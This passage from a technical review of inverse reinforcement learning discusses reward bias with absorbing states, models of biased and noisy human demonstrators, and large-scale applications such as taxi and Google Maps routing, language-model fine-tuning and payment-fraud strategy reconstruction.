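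The formula chosen for the reward can determine its sign. Since D lies between 0 and 1, a reward of −ln(1 − D) is always positive and a reward of ln D is always negative. AIRL adds the two, so its reward can have either sign. It is still exposed to the bias because its training data omit the absorbing state, so it can't learn a reward for that state. The constant that the recovery theorem leaves undetermined also matters here, since adding 1 to the reward at every step gives the policy an incentive to prolong the episode.

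A high score on a task whose episodes can end early is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred anything. The learner can avoid the problem by learning a reward for the absorbing state. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing existing algorithms on fixed-length episodes, where behaviour cannot change the number of steps.

### Recent comparisons

AIRL remains a standard baseline and still performs respectably. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, it came fourth of nine methods by average correlation with the true reward, at 0.66. Two newer adversarial methods that build diffusion models into the discriminator scored similarly, at 0.68 and 0.63. AIRL came third on agreement in ranking, which ignores the exact size of rewards, with 0.74 against 0.85 for the loop-free method. It was also the fastest of the eight older methods on two of the six tasks. Its weakest result was on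 the kitchen task, where the correlation was 0.44.

All of those tests used the environment where the demonstrator had acted. They show that adversarial methods have improved only modestly at recovering a reward there after nine years of further work. The tests don't cover AIRL's distinctive claim that its reward carries over to a changed environment.

Some researchers now avoid training a discriminator altogether. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, describe adversarial methods as less stable, and class GAIL, AIRL and guided cost learning as methods that learn a single task. Their agent first practises reaching goals that it sets for itself, without rewards or demonstrations. When it then sees one demonstration, it infers which goal the demonstrator was pursuing and uses the policy it has already learned for that goal.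 The inference is the calculation that predicted whether the commuter was heading for Market or Office:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp R(path, goal) / Z(goal)

The partition function Z remains, now with one value for each goal, and leaving it out causes mistakes. Almost any path earns some reward for a goal in the middle of a room, so passing near that goal is weak evidence that the demonstrator wanted to be there. Dividing by Z(goal) corrects for this. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method without this term systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator was doing. They avoid computing Z directly by training a network to predict the goal from the path. Their agent outperformed earlier methods that imitate from a single demonstration without further training, on both goal-reaching and ordinary control tasks.

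In exchange, the agent can only consider rewards for reaching some state, a much narrower family than a neural network can represent. This family excludes the reward of a demonstrator who cares how she gets there. For example, if the commuter disliked tolls, her reward would be excluded unless the description of the state included the tolls she had paid.

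## Are people noisy optimisers? Experiments with biased and human demonstrators

Every method so far, whether its reward is a weighted sum or a neural network, assumes that the demonstrator's choices follow the exponential rule, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality. If people deviate from the rule systematically, the method will wrongly attribute the deviation to their preferences. For example, if a commuter takes the 15-minute route out of habit, the method will infer that they don't much mind losing three minutes.

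### Four readings of the noise

The simplest reading of the noise is that the commuter knows the best route but sometimes misses it by mistake. Serious slips should then be rarer than minor ones, in a fixed proportion. Slips should also be independent, so Monday's route doesn't help predict Tuesday's. With her fitted route probabilities of 0.514, 0.305 and 0.181, she should repeat the previous day's route on 39% of mornings.

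The order of her mornings could test this, but the fitting procedure ignores order. If she took the 12-minute route three times running, then the 15-minute route twice, then the 18-minute route, she repeated the previous morning's route on three of the last five mornings. She could also have made the same six trips without ever taking the same route two mornings running. Both sequences average 14 minutes, so they give the same weight. Six mornings are too few to decide between habit and chance, but a year would be enough.

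The noise might instead be deliberate variety, which is the literal reading of the entropy term that Rawat and Rust questioned. The commuter would then keep varying her route even if she knew the fastest one and the mornings were otherwise identical. But if she varied it out of boredom, she would avoid yesterday's route and repeat it on fewer than 39% of mornings. The formula can't predict that because it doesn't take past choices into account.

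If the economists' interpretation is right, the commuter's choices should look less noisy as the analyst records more of the hidden reasons for them, such as the trips to the bakery and the sun on the bridge.

The fourth reading, and the closest to Jaynes's principle, is that the probabilities describe the observer's ignorance. The commuter may be perfectly regular, and this reading makes no prediction about her errors. But ignorance should shrink with observation, and if the observer already knows the reward, the exponential model's probabilities never change. After the commuter has taken the 15-minute route on fifty mornings, the model still gives that route a probability of 0.305 for the next morning.

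None of these readings covers a demonstrator with false beliefs or short foresight, who makes the same serious mistake every time. The formula also assumes that she knows what each action is worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting her estimates approach the true values over time, and points out that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning. A related proposal, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), adjusts the noise level, which standard methods hold fixed, when learning rewards from people's comparisons of AI outputs.

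### Simulated demonstrators with known biases

Reward inference is hard to test on people because nobody knows their true rewards. An experimenter could ask them, but would then need a theory of how their answers relate to what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give this as one of two reasons for simulating demonstrators instead. The other is that an experimenter can't assign a person a single bias.

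They built each bias by changing one part of the Bellman update:

- A myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead, or discounts the future too heavily.
- A demonstrator with an illusion of control raises each outcome's probability to a power and rescales, so likely outcomes seem more certain than they are.
- An optimist inflates the probabilities of good outcomes.
- A demonstrator with "prospect bias" perceives large gains and losses as smaller than they are and weighs losses differently from gains.

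The commuter's bridge illustrates how a bias can be mistaken for a preference. A ship delays her on one morning in ten, but if she squares the probabilities and rescales them, she expects a delay on only about one morning in eighty. The crossing seems to her to take 5.5 minutes on average instead of 9. At Market, she therefore thinks the bridge saves her 5.5 minutes over the direct road, when it really saves 2. A learner that assumes she uses the true odds would infer from how strongly she favours the bridge that she minds each minute nearly three times as much as she does.

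Chan and colleagues tested the biases on 20 random decision problems with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner used exact Bayesian inference, and they scored it by log loss, which is lower when the learner gives the true reward a higher probability. When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias and had observed 30 steps, every type of bias except prospect bias had some strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational demonstrator.

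Biased behaviour can be more informative because it varies more with the reward. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same under all four. The learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 from guessing among four equally likely rewards. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

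This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the learner wrongly assumed exponential noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator headed for a nearby reward because she couldn't see a larger one further off. The learner assumed she had compared the two, so it inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good. Wrong inferences like this can raise the log loss above that of the prior. If 64 rewards start out equally likely, the log loss is 4.2, but a learner that becomes confident in a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9.

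In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength still beat one that assumed exponential noise. However, each demonstrator had only one bias, and the learner had to be given the type.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do without that knowledge. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's whole planning process, then searched for the reward that would make this network produce the observed behaviour. In the easier version of the problem, they trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.

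The demonstrators moved around 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some were optimal, and others were myopic, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or tempted by nearby rewards. Each type came with and without exponential noise. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first three columns of results use a neural-network planner, and the last uses an exact one.

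| Simulated demonstrator | Learner assumes optimality | Learner assumes exponential noise | Learner learns the planner | Exact planner, assumes optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Noise only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Easily tempted, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
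| Average of all twelve types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best average score, but the neural network was a poor planner. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from 87% to 98%. Even for the overconfident demonstrator, an exact planner with the wrong assumption about the demonstrator did better than a network trained on that demonstrator's actual behaviour.

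The scoring only lightly penalised errors caused by biases, though. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well by finding the best square, going there and staying. It can locate that square from a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches it, and so score well even if it gets every other reward wrong. Chan and colleagues' log loss is stricter because it depends on the whole reward.

The learner also needed some starting assumption about the demonstrator's competence. One version learned the planner and the rewards together from a random start, with no known rewards, and earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predicts this kind of trouble. Starting from a network trained to imitate optimal planning raised the average to 86.4%.

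### How wrong can the model be?

Any model of human behaviour will be slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that they can cause large ones. For any data set with continuous actions, they could construct a demonstrator almost identical to the assumed one whose true reward was far from the inferred reward. This demonstrator's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which seems unlikely to happen by accident.

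They also proved that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the assumed and true policies, where c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. When c is small, behaviour reveals little about the reward and the bound is weak. The theorem requires this curvature for every action, which rules out cases such as a person who chooses chocolate more often as its reward rises but switches to vanilla when it rises further. It also assumes that the reward is free of the ambiguities described in the section on proofs.

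Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators with an illusion of control, myopia or a false idea of how a spacecraft responds to its engines. Another was still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the error in the assumed model of the demonstrator.

Hong and colleagues then collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a network to copy their pooled behaviour. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers treated this network as the true demonstrator and moved the learner's model of the demonstrator in stages from near-optimal play towards the network. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model approached the network.

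The experiment had only one unknown, the position of the pad, so the learner could not confuse one preference with another. By the end, the model was also bound to be right, because it was the same network that had generated the data. The result suggests that improving a model of people is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how closely the exponential rule matches human behaviour.

### Similar paths and a robot arm

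In the obstacle experiment described earlier, Bobu and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown rewards by using as a baseline the group that saw one good path on each side. Their similarity model did better than the exponential rule, but people favoured one of the three right-hand paths, where both models had predicted an even split.

Similarity between paths also affects how much a learner infers from a demonstration. If the demonstrated path resembles many others, the exponential model gives it a low probability under any reward, because the similar paths earn almost as much reward. The learner therefore infers too little. It infers too much from a path that resembles few others, and such a path can dominate the inference.

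Bobu and colleagues examined this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The tasks were to keep the mug close to a table, away from a laptop, or away from the person's body. The learner estimated the partition function from a random sample of paths, so the researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples and measured how much the answers varied. In the laptop task, their similarity model gave more consistent answers from a single demonstration when the samples contained 100 paths or fewer. With 300 or more, the two models did equally well.

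When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the advantage reversed. Bobu and colleagues think a few paths with unusual features then dominated the exponential model's inference, which made it consistent. But a learner that always relies on the same few unusual people may be consistently wrong. The experiment can't show which model was more accurate, because the arm had no known reward.

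### Errors that persist

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, test the assumption that a person's actions are independent of each other. In their model, a person first chooses a policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, and then follows it. Better policies are still more likely, but each action is evidence about the next.

Suppose the commuter takes her usual route on 80% of mornings and each of the other two on 10%. Before seeing her drive, the observer uses the exponential model's route probabilities as the probabilities that each route is her usual one. The forecast probability that she takes the 15-minute route starts at 31%, then rises to 64% after one morning on that route and 78% after two. The ordinary model's forecast would stay at 30.5%.

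The test on human data used records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The models had to predict each player's next action from everything the player had done earlier in the episode. In all three kitchen layouts, the exponential model predicted no better than random guessing. The policy model came close to a network trained on other people's play, although it had no human training data and had to adapt within an episode of less than three minutes. Players often repeated the same inefficient move whenever they returned to the same position. The policy model learned to predict these repeated moves, while the exponential model kept predicting the better move.

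This is strong evidence against independent errors, at least over a few minutes of a fast game. It is weaker evidence about reward inference because Laidlaw and Dragan assumed the reward was the game's objective and did not infer it. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour under a known reward can't recover the right reward from behaviour.

In Shah and colleagues' simulations, predictive accuracy was clearly a poor guide to whether the inferred reward was right. For the overconfident demonstrator, the exact planner predicted only 26% of her actions on new maps, yet planning with the reward it inferred achieved 97.5% of the maximum reward. The learner with no starting assumption predicted 73% of her actions, but planning with its inferred reward achieved only 2.6%. The exact planner's accuracy was low partly because several actions are often equally good in these grids.

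### Limited foresight on the road

People may also plan less far ahead than the soft Bellman equations assume. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, analysed how 52 people crossed a simulated road on foot and how 47 overtook cars on a simulated motorway. They modified AIRL to train several policies on one shared reward, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps. Another network set the mix of policies at each moment.

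The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's, in episodes held out from training.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies from moment to moment | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions directly, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

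The third and fourth rows use the same policies, so the differences of 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points are the best evidence that letting the depth vary within an episode helps. In the crossing task, most of the improvement over standard AIRL came from using a single limited depth.

The comparison is less decisive about the exponential rule itself. Standard AIRL had a log loss of 15.7 in the crossing task, while giving all five actions equal probability would score 1.6, so AIRL must often have given nearly all the probability to wrong actions. GAIL, which learns no reward, scored 14.2, so adversarial training may have caused much of the error. The new model scored 1.58, barely better than equal probabilities, even though the action it rated most likely was usually correct.

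Its "depth" should also be interpreted cautiously. Each policy uses a learned estimate of the value beyond its last counted step, so even the shallowest one takes later rewards into account. Kim and colleagues found that people whose inferred depth varied less reported more anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for task scores. They propose testing the interpretation of depth by changing people's foresight directly, for example with time pressure.

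The rewards changed less than the predictions. The new model's rewards correlated with those from standard AIRL at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Rewards from two training runs of the same method correlated only slightly more strongly. A wrong assumption about foresight may therefore have done limited damage to the reward, although both methods could be wrong despite agreeing.

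### Learning from failures

If someone can label a failed attempt, a learner need not treat it as noise. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended MCE IRL to use two sets of demonstrations. The learned policy must match the average features of the successes while moving away from those of the failures. Each feature gets one weight from each set, and the reward uses their sum. The failure weight is

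w(F) = (feature average of the current policy − feature average of the failures) / λ

Suppose failed robot drives come too close to a person ten times on average, the current policy does so four times, and λ is 10. The failure weight is (4 − 10) / 10 = −0.6, which further discourages close approaches. If the failures reach the target as often as the policy does, the failure weight on reaching it is zero. The learner can therefore penalise one aspect of the failures without penalising everything about them. To keep the weights stable, λ starts large and then shrinks, so failures have little effect at first.

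In simulated navigation and factory tasks, the method learned better policies than ordinary MCE IRL. In navigation, it still did better when successful demonstrations came from up to 2,000 starting positions and failed ones from only five.

Shiarlis and colleagues also recorded 47 good drives of a real robot among people and 59 deliberately bad ones in a simulator. They had no true reward to score against, so they used MCE IRL to fit one reward to each set, treated these rewards as the true ones, and generated new demonstrations from them. The extended method again performed better, but these demonstrations came from exactly the model it assumes. Deliberately bad driving may also differ from the mistakes of someone trying to drive well.

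### The case for the exponential rule

The exponential rule's strength is that it gives every possible demonstration some probability, whereas a learner that assumes perfect optimality has to explain each mistake as a preference. Across all twelve types of demonstrator in Shah and colleagues' simulations, the lowest score was 70.7% for a learner that assumed exponential noise and 7.0% for one that assumed optimality. Allowing for noise lowered the score by about 13 percentage points when the demonstrator was optimal, a modest loss compared with the failures it avoided.

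Shiarlis and colleagues chose the maximum-entropy approach partly for this robustness and partly because it gives convex problems when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Richer models of people usually make the problem non-convex. When the demonstrator was overconfident but free of noise, the neural planner's poor planning outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. The rule can also predict well when it is false, as it did for the simulated mechanic whose errors followed a normal distribution.

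Assuming noisy optimality makes a learner robust to scattered errors, but not to systematic ones. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A learner that assumes noisy optimality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The learner could treat one missed deadline as noise, but if the student misses ten in the same way, it will grow more confident that the student wanted to miss them.

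## Evidence from large records of real behaviour

Unlike a simulation, a taxi company's GPS log has no known true reward to compare a fitted reward with, but researchers can measure how well the fitted reward predicts journeys left out of the fitting. Accurate predictions are evidence that the model can forecast what similar people will do in similar circumstances. They are weaker evidence that a machine acting on the reward would do the task as well as the people did, and weaker still that the reward captures the people's motives, because motives should still predict choices after circumstances change.

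Behaviour cloning, which copies actions directly without inferring a reward, is a useful baseline. If it predicts the held-back journeys equally well, accurate prediction of those journeys is not evidence for the inferred reward. Evidence about motives requires comparing the two methods on journeys people made after a change such as a road closure or a new toll.

Economists care most about this last kind of forecast. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that a model that only copied past choices would have had almost no basis for predicting the effect of a tax cut. Economists inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax, then predicted that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

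### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues developed MaxEnt IRL with drivers' routes in mind. Over 12 weeks they collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments and split them at long stops, which gave about 13,000 trips. About 30% of these were too short, circular or noisy to use. They trained on a fifth of the rest, roughly 1,850 trips, and tested on the other 7,403.

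The reward used 22 totals for each route, covering the miles driven by road type, speed band and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. All drivers and destinations shared one set of weights. Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route between them.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
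| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest route under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL was significantly better than every other model on each measure, but most of its improvement over the fastest route came from learning weights. The best-scoring route under the action-based model's weights matched 5.4 percentage points more of the distance than the fastest route did. Switching to MaxEnt IRL's path model, which avoids label bias, added another 1.05 points.

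The gap in log probability looks larger, and it means that a typical test route was almost three times as probable under MaxEnt IRL as under the action-based model. However, this study restricted MaxEnt IRL to reasonably good paths, so each path had fewer competitors. If the action-based model had no such limit, that difference explains part of the gap.

These results are good evidence that the model can predict drivers' routes, but the learned costs are harder to interpret as motives. The conversion to seconds assumes that drivers travel at 65 miles per hour on interstates. The model also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, so 50 extra segments add 70 seconds to a route's cost. Drivers may dislike complicated routes, or they may lose time at junctions, which the 22 counts don't measure. Some of the preferences may also belong to passengers who asked for a particular route.

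The comparison had no behaviour-cloning baseline, although Ziebart and colleagues discuss a candidate, an earlier model by Liao and colleagues that learned the probability of each turn directly from GPS traces. That model needs separate probabilities for every destination and every road closure, so each estimate is based on few trips. This is a sensible argument for learning a reward, and Ziebart and colleagues could have tested it on trips made during an actual closure.

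Snoswell and colleagues studied 19,359 taxi trips in Porto and added an even simpler baseline, the shortest route by distance. Their exact algorithm predicted routes best. The published 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights each matched about a tenth as much of the distance as the shortest route did.

Random outcomes can't explain this failure, because every turn on the map leads to a known road. The published algorithm also gives weight to unfinished journeys, and the Pittsburgh study restricted its paths, so either difference might be responsible. The success in Pittsburgh therefore doesn't guarantee that code following the published algorithm will work.

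### A planner with a short horizon

The same problem arises in Google Maps, on a network of about 200 million road segments. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published application of IRL to a real-world problem.

Soft value iteration spreads information outwards from the destination by one road per pass, so a distant starting point needs many passes. Barnes and colleagues therefore limit the expensive calculation to the next H decisions, in a method they call receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP):

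1. An ordinary shortest-path search finds the best route from every junction to the destination under the current reward.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, the planner runs H passes of soft value iteration.
3. From points along the recorded trip, a simulated traveller makes H random choices with the resulting probabilities, then follows the best route to the end.
4. The learner compares these simulated trips with the recorded one and adjusts the reward.

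The choice of H connects three methods from earlier sections. With H set to 0 and a fitted weight of −0.174 per minute, the commuter always leaves Home for Market, on the 12-minute route. Setting H to 0 gives maximum margin planning if the reward includes the margin.

With H at 1, she compares the best route along each road out of Home, which takes 12 minutes through Market and 15 through Bridge. She chooses Market with 63% probability, as in the action-based model of Bayesian IRL. With H at 2, the planner also counts the 18-minute route through Market, and the probability rises to 70%. This matches MaxEnt IRL because the map is small. On a larger map, the planner converges to MaxEnt IRL as H grows.

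In tests on nine cities, an H of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that travellers may weigh up many routes over the next stretch and simplify the rest. The evidence for this is thin, because RHIP matched only 0.23 percentage points more car trips than the next-best IRL method, and 0.18 points more trips by two-wheelers such as mopeds. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.051 and 0.122).

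The computational case for a short horizon is stronger. MaxEnt training sometimes became unstable when rewards came close to zero, because the sum over looping paths can then become infinite. A finite H avoids this. Barnes and colleagues also simplified the network, for example by merging segments that have only one exit into the next segment, and this simplification helped make training 2.7 times as fast. The final worldwide model still took 1.4 years of processor time on a large cluster of graphics chips.

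### What an exact match measures

Barnes and colleagues report a 16–24% improvement in route quality, measured as the share of trips for which the model's best route exactly matches the traveller's. An average car trip crosses about 100 road segments, and a difference on any one of them makes the whole route count as wrong. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

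| Trips and measure | Hand-set penalties | Learned reward | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars worldwide, exact match | 42.8% | 49.6% | 16% |
| Cars worldwide, overlap | 69.1% | 72.1% | 4% |
| Two-wheelers in the test cities, exact match | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24% |
| Two-wheelers in the test cities, overlap | 71.5% | 75.9% | 6% |

Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. The gain on this measure is much smaller, which suggests that many of the new exact matches replaced routes that were already close. The 24% figure isn't worldwide, because worldwide data were available only for cars.

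An exact match shows that the model predicted the trip, but the word "quality" implies that travellers were better off. Neither measure includes travellers' own opinions of their routes. The trips also came from people who were already getting directions from the app. If someone followed a poor suggestion out of habit, the learner would treat that route as their preference. A trial that offered travellers two routes, without marking either as recommended, would be better evidence of what they want.

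Barnes and colleagues didn't compare their method with behaviour cloning, and they give a practical reason. A cloned policy must give different turn probabilities for each destination, and the app would have to evaluate it at every step of every request. A reward needs only one number per road, so the company can compute the numbers in advance and use a fast search to find routes to any destination. Even so, a comparison with a cloned model that took the destination as an input would have shown how much of the accuracy depends on having a reward.

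### Rewards that repair maps and sensors

Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are separate weights for individual roads. The rest belong to small neural networks that score a road from properties such as its travel time, surface and speed limit. In the nine test cities, the hand-set penalties matched 42.7% of car trips. RHIP matched 46.3% with the networks alone and 50.3% with the weights for individual roads added, so those weights account for more than half of the gain.

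Some of these weights correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the learner gave it a large positive weight. In Spokane, the map showed a blocked road as open, and the learner gave it a large negative weight. The drivers in both places may have only wanted a quick journey, but the map's errors changed the reward inferred for them, as tends to happen when the learner's model of the environment is wrong.

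Rawat and Rust write that the trips revealed trade-offs involving hills, safety and scenery. Barnes and colleagues name none of these among the road properties in their model. A scenic road could receive a high weight of its own, but so could a road with a mapping error, and we can't tell which it is from the weight alone.

Learned rewards can absorb sensor faults in the same way. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) used Maximum Entropy Deep IRL to learn driving costs for a modified golf cart. Over a year, 13 people drove it along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. Laser scanners measured the ground around the vehicle, and a network converted the measurements into a cost for each cell of a grid 25 metres across.

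The learned costs predicted the drivers' paths better than the baseline, a hand-designed cost map that the research group already used. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether each map could separate safe paths from collisions. They set a cost limit strict enough to reject every artificial path that hit an obstacle, then counted how many real, safely driven paths it also rejected.

| Scanner | Hand-designed costs | Learned costs |
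|---|---|---|
| Correctly aligned | 44% of safe paths rejected | 21% rejected |
| Misaligned | 97% rejected | 53% rejected |

A tilt error of as little as one degree in a scanner can make flat ground look like an obstacle. The network learned that people drove over such ground anyway. This is useful for a vehicle with a misaligned scanner, but the learned cost then depends on the misalignment as well as on the drivers' preferences, and it might be wrong once someone realigns the scanner.

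The test is also weak evidence of how well the network would perform in unfamiliar places. The data contained over 25,000 paths of about 15 metres each, which add up to 375 kilometres, but the vehicle had driven only a little over 120 kilometres. The paths therefore overlapped, and because they were split randomly into training and test sets, many test paths probably covered ground that was also in the training set.

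Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that there are no true costs to compare the learned costs with. They also found that the learned costs were blurred near obstacles, because drivers kept to the middle of the path and gave little evidence about its edges. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) started from a hand-designed cost function and refined it with demonstrations.

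The Milton Keynes results support using the learned reward to predict driving, and show that learning from drivers can beat one hand-made design. The right baseline for the reward would be a network that predicts the next movement directly from the same laser data. Testing both in another town, with a realigned scanner, would show whether the reward had captured how people like to drive.

### Comparisons with plain copying

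Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on example answers. The usual method raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the examples, given the text before it. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so any study that improves on this method already includes a comparison with the right baseline.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote inverse soft Q-learning as ordinary fine-tuning with one extra term. For each token in the examples, the loss to minimise is

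−ln π(a | s) + λ [V(s) + ln π(a | s) − γV(s′)]²

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning objective, and setting λ to zero leaves only that term. The square bracket contains the reward implied by the policy and the state values, using the formula from the section on proofs that left one free number per state. The extra term favours state values that keep these rewards small. For example, if the next token has a probability of 0.5, ln π is −0.69. With γ equal to 1, the extra term is then zero if the next state's value is 0.69 below the current one, and 0.48λ if the two values are equal.

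The method doesn't need a second network for state values. A language model gives every possible token a score, and adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so the IRL version can use that level to represent the value of the state.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on tasks including summarising news and solving arithmetic word problems. IRL performed as well as ordinary fine-tuning or slightly better, with the clearest gains in arithmetic, and produced more varied answers. Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary fine-tuning also increased variety, but performance fell sharply. These comparisons are direct evidence that IRL can improve imitation.

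These results are not evidence about what the writers of the examples valued, since a correct sum is correct whatever its author wanted. Wulfmeier and colleagues also analysed the learned rewards and found signs that they could be useful in later training. The natural baseline for such a reward is the log-probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model gives to an answer, because this log-probability is itself a reward that fits the examples. If people's judgements of new answers agreed more closely with the IRL reward than with this baseline, IRL would have recovered something that fine-tuning had missed.

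Learning a better reward from examples would be useful because people's comparisons of pairs of answers, the usual source, are slow and expensive to collect. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) uses the maximum-entropy approach to learn a reward and a policy together from example answers.

Payment fraud provides a comparison case in which the demonstrators have good reason to hide their aims. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 million payments on a platform run by Ant International. Each action is a payment, described by its card, device, amount and waiting time. The state is the history of earlier payments and whether they succeeded. There are too many possible payments to list, so the learner chooses among 64 candidates at each step. It takes 48 of them from changes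 that fraudsters made in similar situations and creates the other 16 by recombining payment details more freely.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, including combinations such as switching cards on the same device after the platform rejects a payment. The learner alternates between matching the fraudsters' average features and improving its policy, while a fixed model simulates the platform's responses. The policy then generates artificial fraud to train fraud detectors.

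He and colleagues compared this with behaviour cloning, which used the same candidates and network design, and with repeating real fraud examples. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of fraud that each detector found among the 2% of payments it rated riskiest.

| Detector | Repeated real fraud | Behaviour cloning | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own | +1.09 | −0.36 | +1.62 |
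| TabFormer (payment sequences) | −1.68 | −2.97 | −1.61 |
| GraphSAGE (links between payments) | +1.10 | +3.38 | +4.56 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.33 | −1.27 | −0.05 |

Adding artificial fraud generated by IRL gave better results than adding fraud generated by cloning for all four detectors, but it improved only two of them. For the platform's own detector, repeating real examples gave two-thirds of the benefit that IRL did. On a smaller public data set without payment outcomes, all four detectors caught a smaller share of fraud when IRL's artificial fraud was added.

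In a 30-day trial on live payments, two detectors trained with the artificial fraud caught about 3 percentage points more fraud than versions trained without it. They found 393 additional fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses. The trial is strong evidence that the artificial fraud helps, but it didn't include a detector trained on cloned fraud, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from learning a reward.

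Cloning imitated real fraud more closely than IRL did, but its artificial sequences were less useful for training detectors. It matched real fraud better on four of five measures, including the share of real sequences that had a similar artificial one (24.4% against 18.1%). IRL did better only on patterns that span two consecutive payments.

He and colleagues also used the reward to find suspicious tactics, such as one fraudster's attempts to use several cards in quick succession for the same amount, then try again with a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones. Investigators can use such a pattern without knowing the motive behind it.

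The learned reward represents switching cards after a rejection as something fraudsters like to do. More plausibly, they want money and switch cards because of how the platform responds. If the platform changed its rules, He and colleagues could test the two explanations. They could retrain the policy on the old reward under the new rules, then compare its predictions with those of the cloned policy and with what fraudsters do next.

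## Comparison with inverse reward design: which features matter

The methods described so far all infer a reward from people's behavior. Inverse reward design (IRD) starts from a reward function written by an engineer, who has certain situations in mind and checks that the function works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) calls the written reward a proxy and treats it as evidence about the reward the engineer intended.

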